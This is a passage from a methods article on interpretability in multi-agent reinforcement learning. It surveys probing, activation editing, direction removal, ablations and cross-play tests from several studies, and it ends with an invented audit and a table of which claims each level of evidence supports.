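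Poupart and colleagues describe interpretability work on multi-agent reinforcement learning as "anecdotal". One of the clearest demonstrations that an agent uses decoded information comes from a single-player puzzle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. A wrong push can make a level impossible, so planning ahead helps.

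Bush and colleagues first looked for a plan in the agent's activations. For every square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. The network stores 32 numbers for each square in each of its three layers, and the main probes used only the numbers for the square they were making predictions about. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes on different levels.

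The agent never visits many of the squares, so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues avoided this by using the macro F1 score, which counts rare answers as much as common ones. The probes did far better on the agent's activations than on the raw observation. Letting them also read neighbouring squares helped considerably on the raw observation but made little difference on the activations, which suggests that the agent stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

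Then they edited the plan by adding a probe's vector for one answer, $w_k$, to a square's activations, which should make the agent represent that answer more strongly:

$$g'=g+w_k$$

They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. Then they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent itself in some levels and for a box in others. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar length.

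| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe vectors worked much better than the random ones in almost every case, and they produced a specific behaviour that Bush and colleagues had chosen in advance, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information. In five of the six comparisons, the random vectors also sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. The results varied a lot from one set of random vectors to another, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Without the random vectors as a control, the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer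 would look like stronger evidence than it is.

The same design would work for an opponent. If a probe can read whether an opponent is about to attack from the left or the right, a researcher could add the "left" vector to the agent's activations and predict that the agent will move to defend the left. Adding the "right" vector should have the opposite effect, and adding a random vector of the same length should have no consistent effect. A probe vector targets one fact, whereas activation patching brings in everything that differs between two states.

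Jeon, Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on driving models. They edited the activations for one nearby vehicle so that a probe would read a different future position for it, then used a second probe to read the policy's planned route for its own car. The planned route changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy, 37 of 58 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for SMART, a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. Information about the other vehicle therefore reaches the part of the network that holds the plan. However, these figures count changes in the second probe's readings, which don't guarantee that the car would steer differently.

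The results also show that information can arrive too late to help. In recordings leading up to collisions, the probe's signal for the area around the car rose clearly only in the last ten steps, or about one second before impact. A probe score averaged over whole journeys could still look good.

### Remove the information while the game continues

Researchers can also remove information and let the game continue, which makes the experiment a closed-loop test. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) did this in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* with language models that played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and exchanged a short message before each round. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

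Lorè and colleagues collected activations for messages that stressed mutual benefit and for messages that put the sender first. They took the difference between the two averages, balanced so that the partner's previous action could not explain it, and scaled it to length 1. This gave a direction $d$, which they removed from the activations $h$ whenever a model chose an action:

$$h'=h-(h^\top d)\,d$$

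For instance, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $d$ is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), which keeps the part of $h$ at right angles to $d$.

Removing the direction made the players switch actions between rounds far more often. When Lorè and colleagues edited layer 22 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the switching rate rose from 6% to 70%. Editing layer 20 of Falcon 3 7B raised it by 58 percentage points. Edits up to layer 18 produced no significant increase in either model. Qwen's choices in each round were still confident but kept alternating, so its play had not simply become random.

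The experiment shows that behaviour over a whole game can depend on one direction in a late layer. It is less clear what that direction represents. Messages about mutual benefit also favour one of the two actions, so the direction may represent the player's own next move rather than anything about its partner. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they did not repeat the removal with random directions. Activations have thousands of entries, so a random direction usually overlaps with them very little, and removing it would barely change them. A fair control would change the activations by the same amount in another direction.

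For an agent with an opponent, the equivalent experiment would remove the direction in the agent's activations that a probe uses to decode the opponent's goal, then let the agent keep playing. The researcher should also train a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe can still decode the goal, the agent may still be able to use it, so unchanged play wouldn't show that the agent ignores its opponent.

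### When the representation changes but the map does not

Better representations don't always show up in attention maps, which is why most of this testing is needed. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from robot control. The method changes a trained policy while it runs, without retraining it. In the last third of the layers, it replaces each layer's update to the activations with a running average of that update and those before it. This is meant to keep information about the relevant object from fading just before the policy chooses its actions.

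Zhao and colleagues measured the effect by covering the object in the camera image with the image's average colour. They then calculated how much the activations changed, relative to their original length:

$$\text{object awareness}=\frac{\|h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{covered}}\|}{\|h_{\text{original}}\|}$$

In layer 18 of π0.5, the robot policy discussed earlier, STAR raised this score from 0.056 to 0.087, a 55% increase in how strongly the activations responded to the object. The attention maps in the late layers looked much the same with and without STAR, as did the share of attention on the object, so comparing only the maps would have missed this increase.

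The measure shows that the activations depend on the object, but not which facts about the object they contain, so it can't replace a probe. Some of the rise also seems to be a general increase in sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues covered equally large areas elsewhere in the image as a control. Covering the object had 1.81 times the effect of the control with the ordinary policy and 1.98 times with STAR. Those ratios imply that the response to the control areas also rose, by about 42%.

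The effect on performance was also uneven. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, STAR raised π0.5's average success rate from 48.2% to 50.1%. All of that gain came from one of the five sets of tasks, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%, and the average over the other four fell slightly. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 19 of 40 attempts with STAR and 17 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

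## Show that the representation is better and explains the better play

Even if an agent uses what it represents about its opponents, its extra wins may come from something else. To attribute those wins to the representation, researchers need to show that the new agent represents its opponents better than the old agent does, and that its advantage in play shrinks when it can't use that representation.

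### Three meanings of "better"

A representation can be better because it contains more information about other players, makes the same information easier to read out, or improves play. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

| Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| More information | Train probes ranging from linear to very flexible on many examples from each agent, and compare the best scores on new episodes. |
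| Easier to read out | Compare the scores of linear probes, or the number of examples they need to reach the same score. |
| Improves play | Compare win rates with and without the information, against both familiar and unfamiliar players. |

Suppose one agent stores an opponent's next move as a single number, 1 for left and −1 for right. Another stores two numbers, each 1 or −1, that match if the opponent will go left and differ if it will go right. If the four combinations of those two numbers are equally common, a linear probe can be right every time on the first agent but at most 75% of the time on the second. A more flexible probe can be right every time on both. The second agent may still play just as well if its later layers can combine the two numbers.

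The comparison also depends on which fact the probe predicts. In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions*, Dai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how objects move, using pairs of recordings with shared properties as a training signal. When the pairs shared only an object's mass, linear probes scored an R² of 0.53 for mass and 0.31 for drag. When the pairs shared both properties, the score rose to 0.93 for drag but fell to 0.07 for mass, so neither representation was better overall. The same problem arises in games. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that no fixed notion of an opponent's intent is the most informative in every environment. Researchers should therefore choose which fact to probe before comparing agents, and explain why it should matter in that game.

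A high probe score doesn't show that the decoded fact is what makes the activations useful. In one test, Dai and colleagues decoded an object's physical properties almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.996. Yet a predictor given the activations had 22.8% lower error over 32 steps than one given the decoded properties. In another test, the predictor given the activations had 2.1% higher error.

*PACT* (2025) trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. One part of the training pushes apart the activations for different types of teammate. Adding this part made the types easier to separate and improved coordination, and the paper attributes the improvement to the separation. But the same change produced both results, so this experiment can't show that one caused the other. Removing the information about teammate type from the trained agent would test this more directly.

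Information about other agents also helps more in some games than in others. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed the part of its system that predicts teammates' behaviour. In StarCraft battles with many units, performance often fell to zero. In Cooperative Pong, the predictor helped little or not at all, and in some runs it made play worse.

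### Why more wins and a sharper map are not enough

A new method usually changes several things at once, and some of them can improve play and sharpen attention without one causing the other. A larger network may learn both sharper attention and better tactics, so the comparison needs a version of the old agent with a network of the same size. Longer training can increase the norm of a head's query vectors, which sharpens its attention map, while other layers learn when to retreat. Sharper attention can even accompany worse play, as in Hong's StarCraft agents, where the version with more concentrated attention won less often.

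Training choices that don't involve attention can have very large effects on win rate. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), the full agent won 77.1% of its games against a random opponent. A version trained without a mixture of opponents won 21.6%. A version without rescaled inputs won 12.6%, even though it had been winning 97% to 100% of its recent games in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself.

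Removing one component is better than comparing two unrelated agents, but it still may not show that the change in the attention map explains the change in score. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026), in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents to reach targets and press buttons among obstacles. Part of the network estimates each object's relevance, and the attention layers scale their weights by these estimates. Without this step, returns fell substantially in two button-pressing tasks, and the attention maps no longer concentrated on the target.

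The scaling step therefore affects both attention and performance. But as with STAIRS-Former's ablations, the weaker focus may not have caused the lower returns. Changing the trained agent's attention weights would test this more directly.

### Test the agent with players it has not met

An agent that has only learned the habits of its training partners can seem to understand other players. Cross-play tests for this by pairing agents from separate training runs. If two agents from the same run score 90 together but agents from different runs average 40, much of their success depends on habits specific to their training run.

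A low score with an unfamiliar partner may also mean that the partner is bad. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, therefore estimates the best return any agent could achieve with each teammate. It trains a dedicated agent for most of the teammates, tries all of these agents with every teammate, and takes the highest return for each teammate. A score of 40 is much better with a teammate whose best possible return is 50 than with one whose best is 100. The same results show whether the test teammates are varied, because varied teammates should each do well with the agent trained for them and worse with the others.

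Transfer tests can also use entirely different tasks. In 2019, OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world, and the agents learned to build shelters and to use ramps to get over obstacles. OpenAI then fine-tuned them on five tasks that tested skills such as counting objects, remembering locations and building. It compared them with agents whose earlier training had rewarded exploration, and with networks with no earlier training. The hide-and-seek agents learned faster and reached higher final rewards in three of the five tasks.

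The comparison varied the agents' earlier training, so the gains come from that training signal and not from attention. The gains also provide little evidence about how the agents represented opponents, because none of the five tasks required predicting another player's actions. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so faster learning may reflect a good starting point more than information the network already contained. Freezing the network and training only a new output layer would be a stricter test.

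### Football agents with and without attention

*Agent-Centric Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shang, Espeholt and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated football teams with and without an attention module. The module let each player use the features the network had computed for its teammates. All teams trained for 4.5 billion frames against the same opponents, which had learned through self-play. Only teams with attention reached a positive average return.

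They then held a tournament between four versions of each kind of team, which differed in pre-training and in whether players also learned to predict their own next positions. In the 320 matches between the two kinds, the teams with attention won 193, drew 76 and lost 51. This is good evidence for the module, because the teams had trained against the same opponents and faced new ones in the tournament. The extra prediction task can't explain the difference, since the attention teams were also ahead when neither side was trained on it.

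It is less clear why the module helped. It gave players access to their teammates' features, and sharing that information may have helped regardless of which teammates received the most weight. Comparing the module with a version that weighted all teammates equally would help show whether the learned weights mattered. Extra capacity seems less likely to be the whole reason, because the module lowered performance in a related task where the agent controlled only one player at a time.

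There is also no sign that attention gave the network more information about where players would go. When Shang and colleagues trained networks only to predict each player's next position, attention brought no significant advantage. But a next position is fairly easy to predict, and these networks had not learned to play, so the test doesn't rule out that attention gives a trained agent better information about tactics.

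The paper's attention map shows one of the module's two heads, which gives most weight to teammates near the ball. That weighting is plausible, but the tournament doesn't test it. The advantage also depended on the opponent. Against the game's simpler built-in AI, teams without attention scored more, because they had learned to trick it into offside positions.

### Agents that infer their teammates' attention

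Long, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Attention Agents for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained agents to estimate what their teammates were attending to. They first trained an agent that gives attention weights to possible goals, such as landmarks and other players, then trained a second network to predict those weights from the agent's observations and past actions. In the final stage, the agent applies this network to its teammates and adjusts its own attention in response.

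To test the agents with unfamiliar players, they formed random groups from agents trained by six methods. These are average rewards for three of the methods:

| Game and role | No attention (MAPPO) | Attention | Attention plus inferred attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over landmarks | 31.8 | 283.9 | 404.1 |
| Navigation | 251.1 | 328.2 | 498.0 |
| Grassland, sheep | −84.5 | −10.0 | 28.6 |
| Grassland, wolf | 27.9 | 93.7 | 101.2 |
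| Adversary, sheep | −114.0 | −23.2 | −16.9 |
| Adversary, wolf | 48.8 | 107.9 | 110.2 |

Adding attention brought most of the gain in every row except Navigation. The further gain from inferring teammates' attention was large in the cooperative games and small for the wolves. Both attention agents trained for 40 million steps in total, so extra practice in the game doesn't explain the difference between them.

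Long and colleagues credit the further gain to the inferred attention, which implies that its content matters. But only the agent that inferred attention received its teammates' past actions and observations, and these inputs alone may have helped. A fairer control would give the same inputs to the ordinary attention agent. Another would keep the inputs but shuffle the inferred weights between teammates.

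The agents' inputs describe objects with learned direction fields instead of plain positions. Another ablation shows that these fields alone don't explain the inferring agent's better play. When Long and colleagues gave that agent plain positions, its score in Spread fell from 404 to 349, which was still higher than the 254 that the ordinary attention agent scored in the same groups with the direction fields.

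The second network identified the most-attended goal with nearly 100% accuracy, but that test used an agent with the same kind of attention. The MAPPO agents have no attention weights to infer, and nobody knows the correct weights for a human. If the inferences help with those partners, they may work as rough guesses about where a partner is going.

In the human experiment, five people played five rounds with each type of teammate in each of five roles. Agents that inferred attention had the highest average reward in four of the five roles. In Spread, they averaged 332, compared with 272 for agents with ordinary attention. However, these are the agents' own rewards. The paper averages the humans' rewards across all teammate types in each role, so it doesn't show which teammates helped people most. In Spread, an agent can raise its own reward by reaching a landmark quickly, whether or not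 that helps its human partner.

### Partners that can see each other's attention

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduced MATE, in which each agent receives its partner's previous attention map as part of its input. An extra training loss encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE also uses other-play, which shuffles features such as colours and positions differently for each agent during training, so the pair can't settle on a rule like "always pick green".

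In their simplest game, two agents must privately pick the same one of five cards after seven steps in which they can see each other's attention. Over 48 seeds, MATE agents succeeded 87% of the time with partners from their own training run and 82% with partners from other runs. Chance is 20%. The ablations show how the parts depend on one another:

- Without other-play, agents always agreed with their own training partners but were at chance with new ones.
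- Without the partner's map, agents did no better than other-play alone, which was at chance with both kinds of partner.
- Without the loss that ties attention to objects, agents were also at chance with new partners.

All the methods used the same attention-based network, so an attention mechanism alone wasn't enough to produce the gain. It also required the content of the partner's attention map and a training signal that gave the map a meaning new partners could share. Agents trained with an earlier method, which only rewards them for attending to the same places, agreed perfectly with partners from the same training run but only at chance level with new ones.

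The experiment doesn't show that attention is a better signal than others. Agents in this game can point at cards before choosing, but their partners don't see where they point. Showing each agent where its partner points, with a similar training loss, would test whether the signal has to be attention.

The results were less decisive in a harder cooking game, where Benintendi and colleagues trained 12 seeds. With new partners, MATE scored 132 (standard error 3) and the best alternative scored 125 (standard error 14), so the difference could easily be due to chance. They tested only with AI partners and ran the ablations only on the card game.

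### A representation that helps mostly during training

A representation can improve an agent's training even if the finished agent no longer needs it. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) studied two agents that compete for food on a small grid and can see only nearby cells. One agent had a transformer that predicted which food the opponent was heading for. The agent received this prediction as an extra input, in the form of a heatmap that shows the probabilities of the opponent's destinations, not attention weights.

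Some training runs without the predictor failed badly in three of the four settings that used the simplest learning rule, but none with the predictor did. Petran and Edelkamp then set the heatmap to zero while the trained agents played. On a map with closely packed food, the agents kept their advantage, so the predictor had helped mainly by making training more stable. On a map with scattered food, the agent relied on the predictions during play, though less when it could see further.

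The advantage carried over to a new opponent that also collected food. It disappeared in well-trained agents when the opponent chased the agent instead, which makes sense because predicting a food target is then little use. Extra data may explain part of the benefit, since the predictor had first learned from simulated games between scripted players. When the researchers skipped this step in early runs, the agent learned to ignore the heatmap.

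### A full audit

In this invented example, agents A and B play the same battle game. B, the new agent, has a sharper attention map. Their networks are the same size and had the same training data. The researchers want to know whether B wins more because it better represents which of four units an opponent will attack next.

They train probes to predict that target. At every step of new battles, they then remove the probes' directions from each agent's activations. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions. Each win rate comes from 2,000 battles.

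| Measurement | Agent A | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 55% | 70% | 15 points |
| Probe accuracy (chance is 25%) | 48% | 66% | 18 points |
| Win rate without the target information | 52% | 57% | 5 points |
| Win rate without a random subspace | 55% | 69% | 14 points |

The probes show that opponents' next targets are easier to decode from B. If flexible probes show a similar difference, B probably also has more of this information. The win rates then connect the information to play. Removing it costs B 13 points and A only 3, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5:

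$$(70-55)-(57-52)=10$$

Removing random directions narrows the gap by only 1 point. About 9 or 10 of the 15 points therefore seem to depend on the directions that carry target information, and the rest remain unexplained.

The standard error of the 10-point change is about 2.2 points, so chance in the battles is unlikely to explain it. With 200 battles per condition, the standard error would be about 7 points and the evidence would be much weaker. A claim about the two methods would also need several seeds of each.

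The result could still be misleading if removing the target directions damages B's network more than removing random ones does. For example, the target directions might account for 10% of the variation in B's activations and the random directions for only 1%. A fair control would remove other directions that also account for 10% but carry no target information. If B then scores 61% and A scores 54%, the gap is 7 points, and most of the apparent effect could come from disrupting B's network. If they score 69% and 55%, the gap is 14 points, and the original interpretation is much safer.

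Three other checks would help:

1. **Train new probes after the removal.** This shows whether any of the target information remains.
2. **Probe for other facts.** The removed directions may also carry B's own health or its next move. If those scores fall too, the lost wins may have nothing to do with opponents.
3. **Give A the information.** The researchers can add the opponent's true next target to A's input and train A further, with an equal amount of extra training for a copy that doesn't receive it. If only the informed copy improves, the information is valuable in this game.

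The remaining 5 points could still come from the representation. Petran and Edelkamp found that information about an opponent can help an agent learn skills that it keeps after the information is gone. To measure this effect, the researchers would have to train new agents that never receive the information.

So far the audit doesn't cover the heatmap. To include it, the researchers can make B attend equally to all opponents while it plays. Suppose this lowers B's win rate from 70% to 60% and the accuracy of newly trained probes from 66% to 50%. Suppose also that, once the target information has been removed, the same change lowers the win rate only from 57% to 56%. Selective attention then adds 10 points to the win rate when the information is available and 1 point when it isn't, which suggests that it helps mainly by bringing in that information. This test needs the same controls for damage.

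Finally, the researchers should repeat the audit with opponents that neither agent met in training. If B's advantage disappears against these opponents, B may have learned the habits of particular opponents rather than a more general way to predict targets.

### What each level of evidence lets a paper claim

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A heatmap from selected states | "In these states, this head gives most of its weight to opponent 1." |
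| Maps from the same states for both methods, with several seeds | "Agents trained with the new method attend more to opponents within range." |
| Moving the attention changes the action as predicted | "The agent's choice of target depends on where this head attends." |
| Hiding or altering an opponent changes the action, and similar changes elsewhere don't | "The agent relies on what it sees of this opponent." |
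| Probes do better on the new agent than on the old agent, the raw observation and an untrained network | "Opponents' next targets are easier to decode from the new agent's activations." |
| Editing the decoded information changes the action as predicted, and random edits don't | "The agent uses information about opponents' next targets." |
| Removing the information closes much of the gap in win rate, equally large control removals don't, and the result holds across seeds | "Much of the new agent's advantage depends on information about opponents' next targets." |
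| The previous result also holds with unfamiliar opponents | "This is also true against opponents the agents did not meet in training." |
| Equal attention lowers both probe accuracy and win rate, but costs few wins once the information is gone | "The new attention pattern improves play mainly by bringing in this information." |
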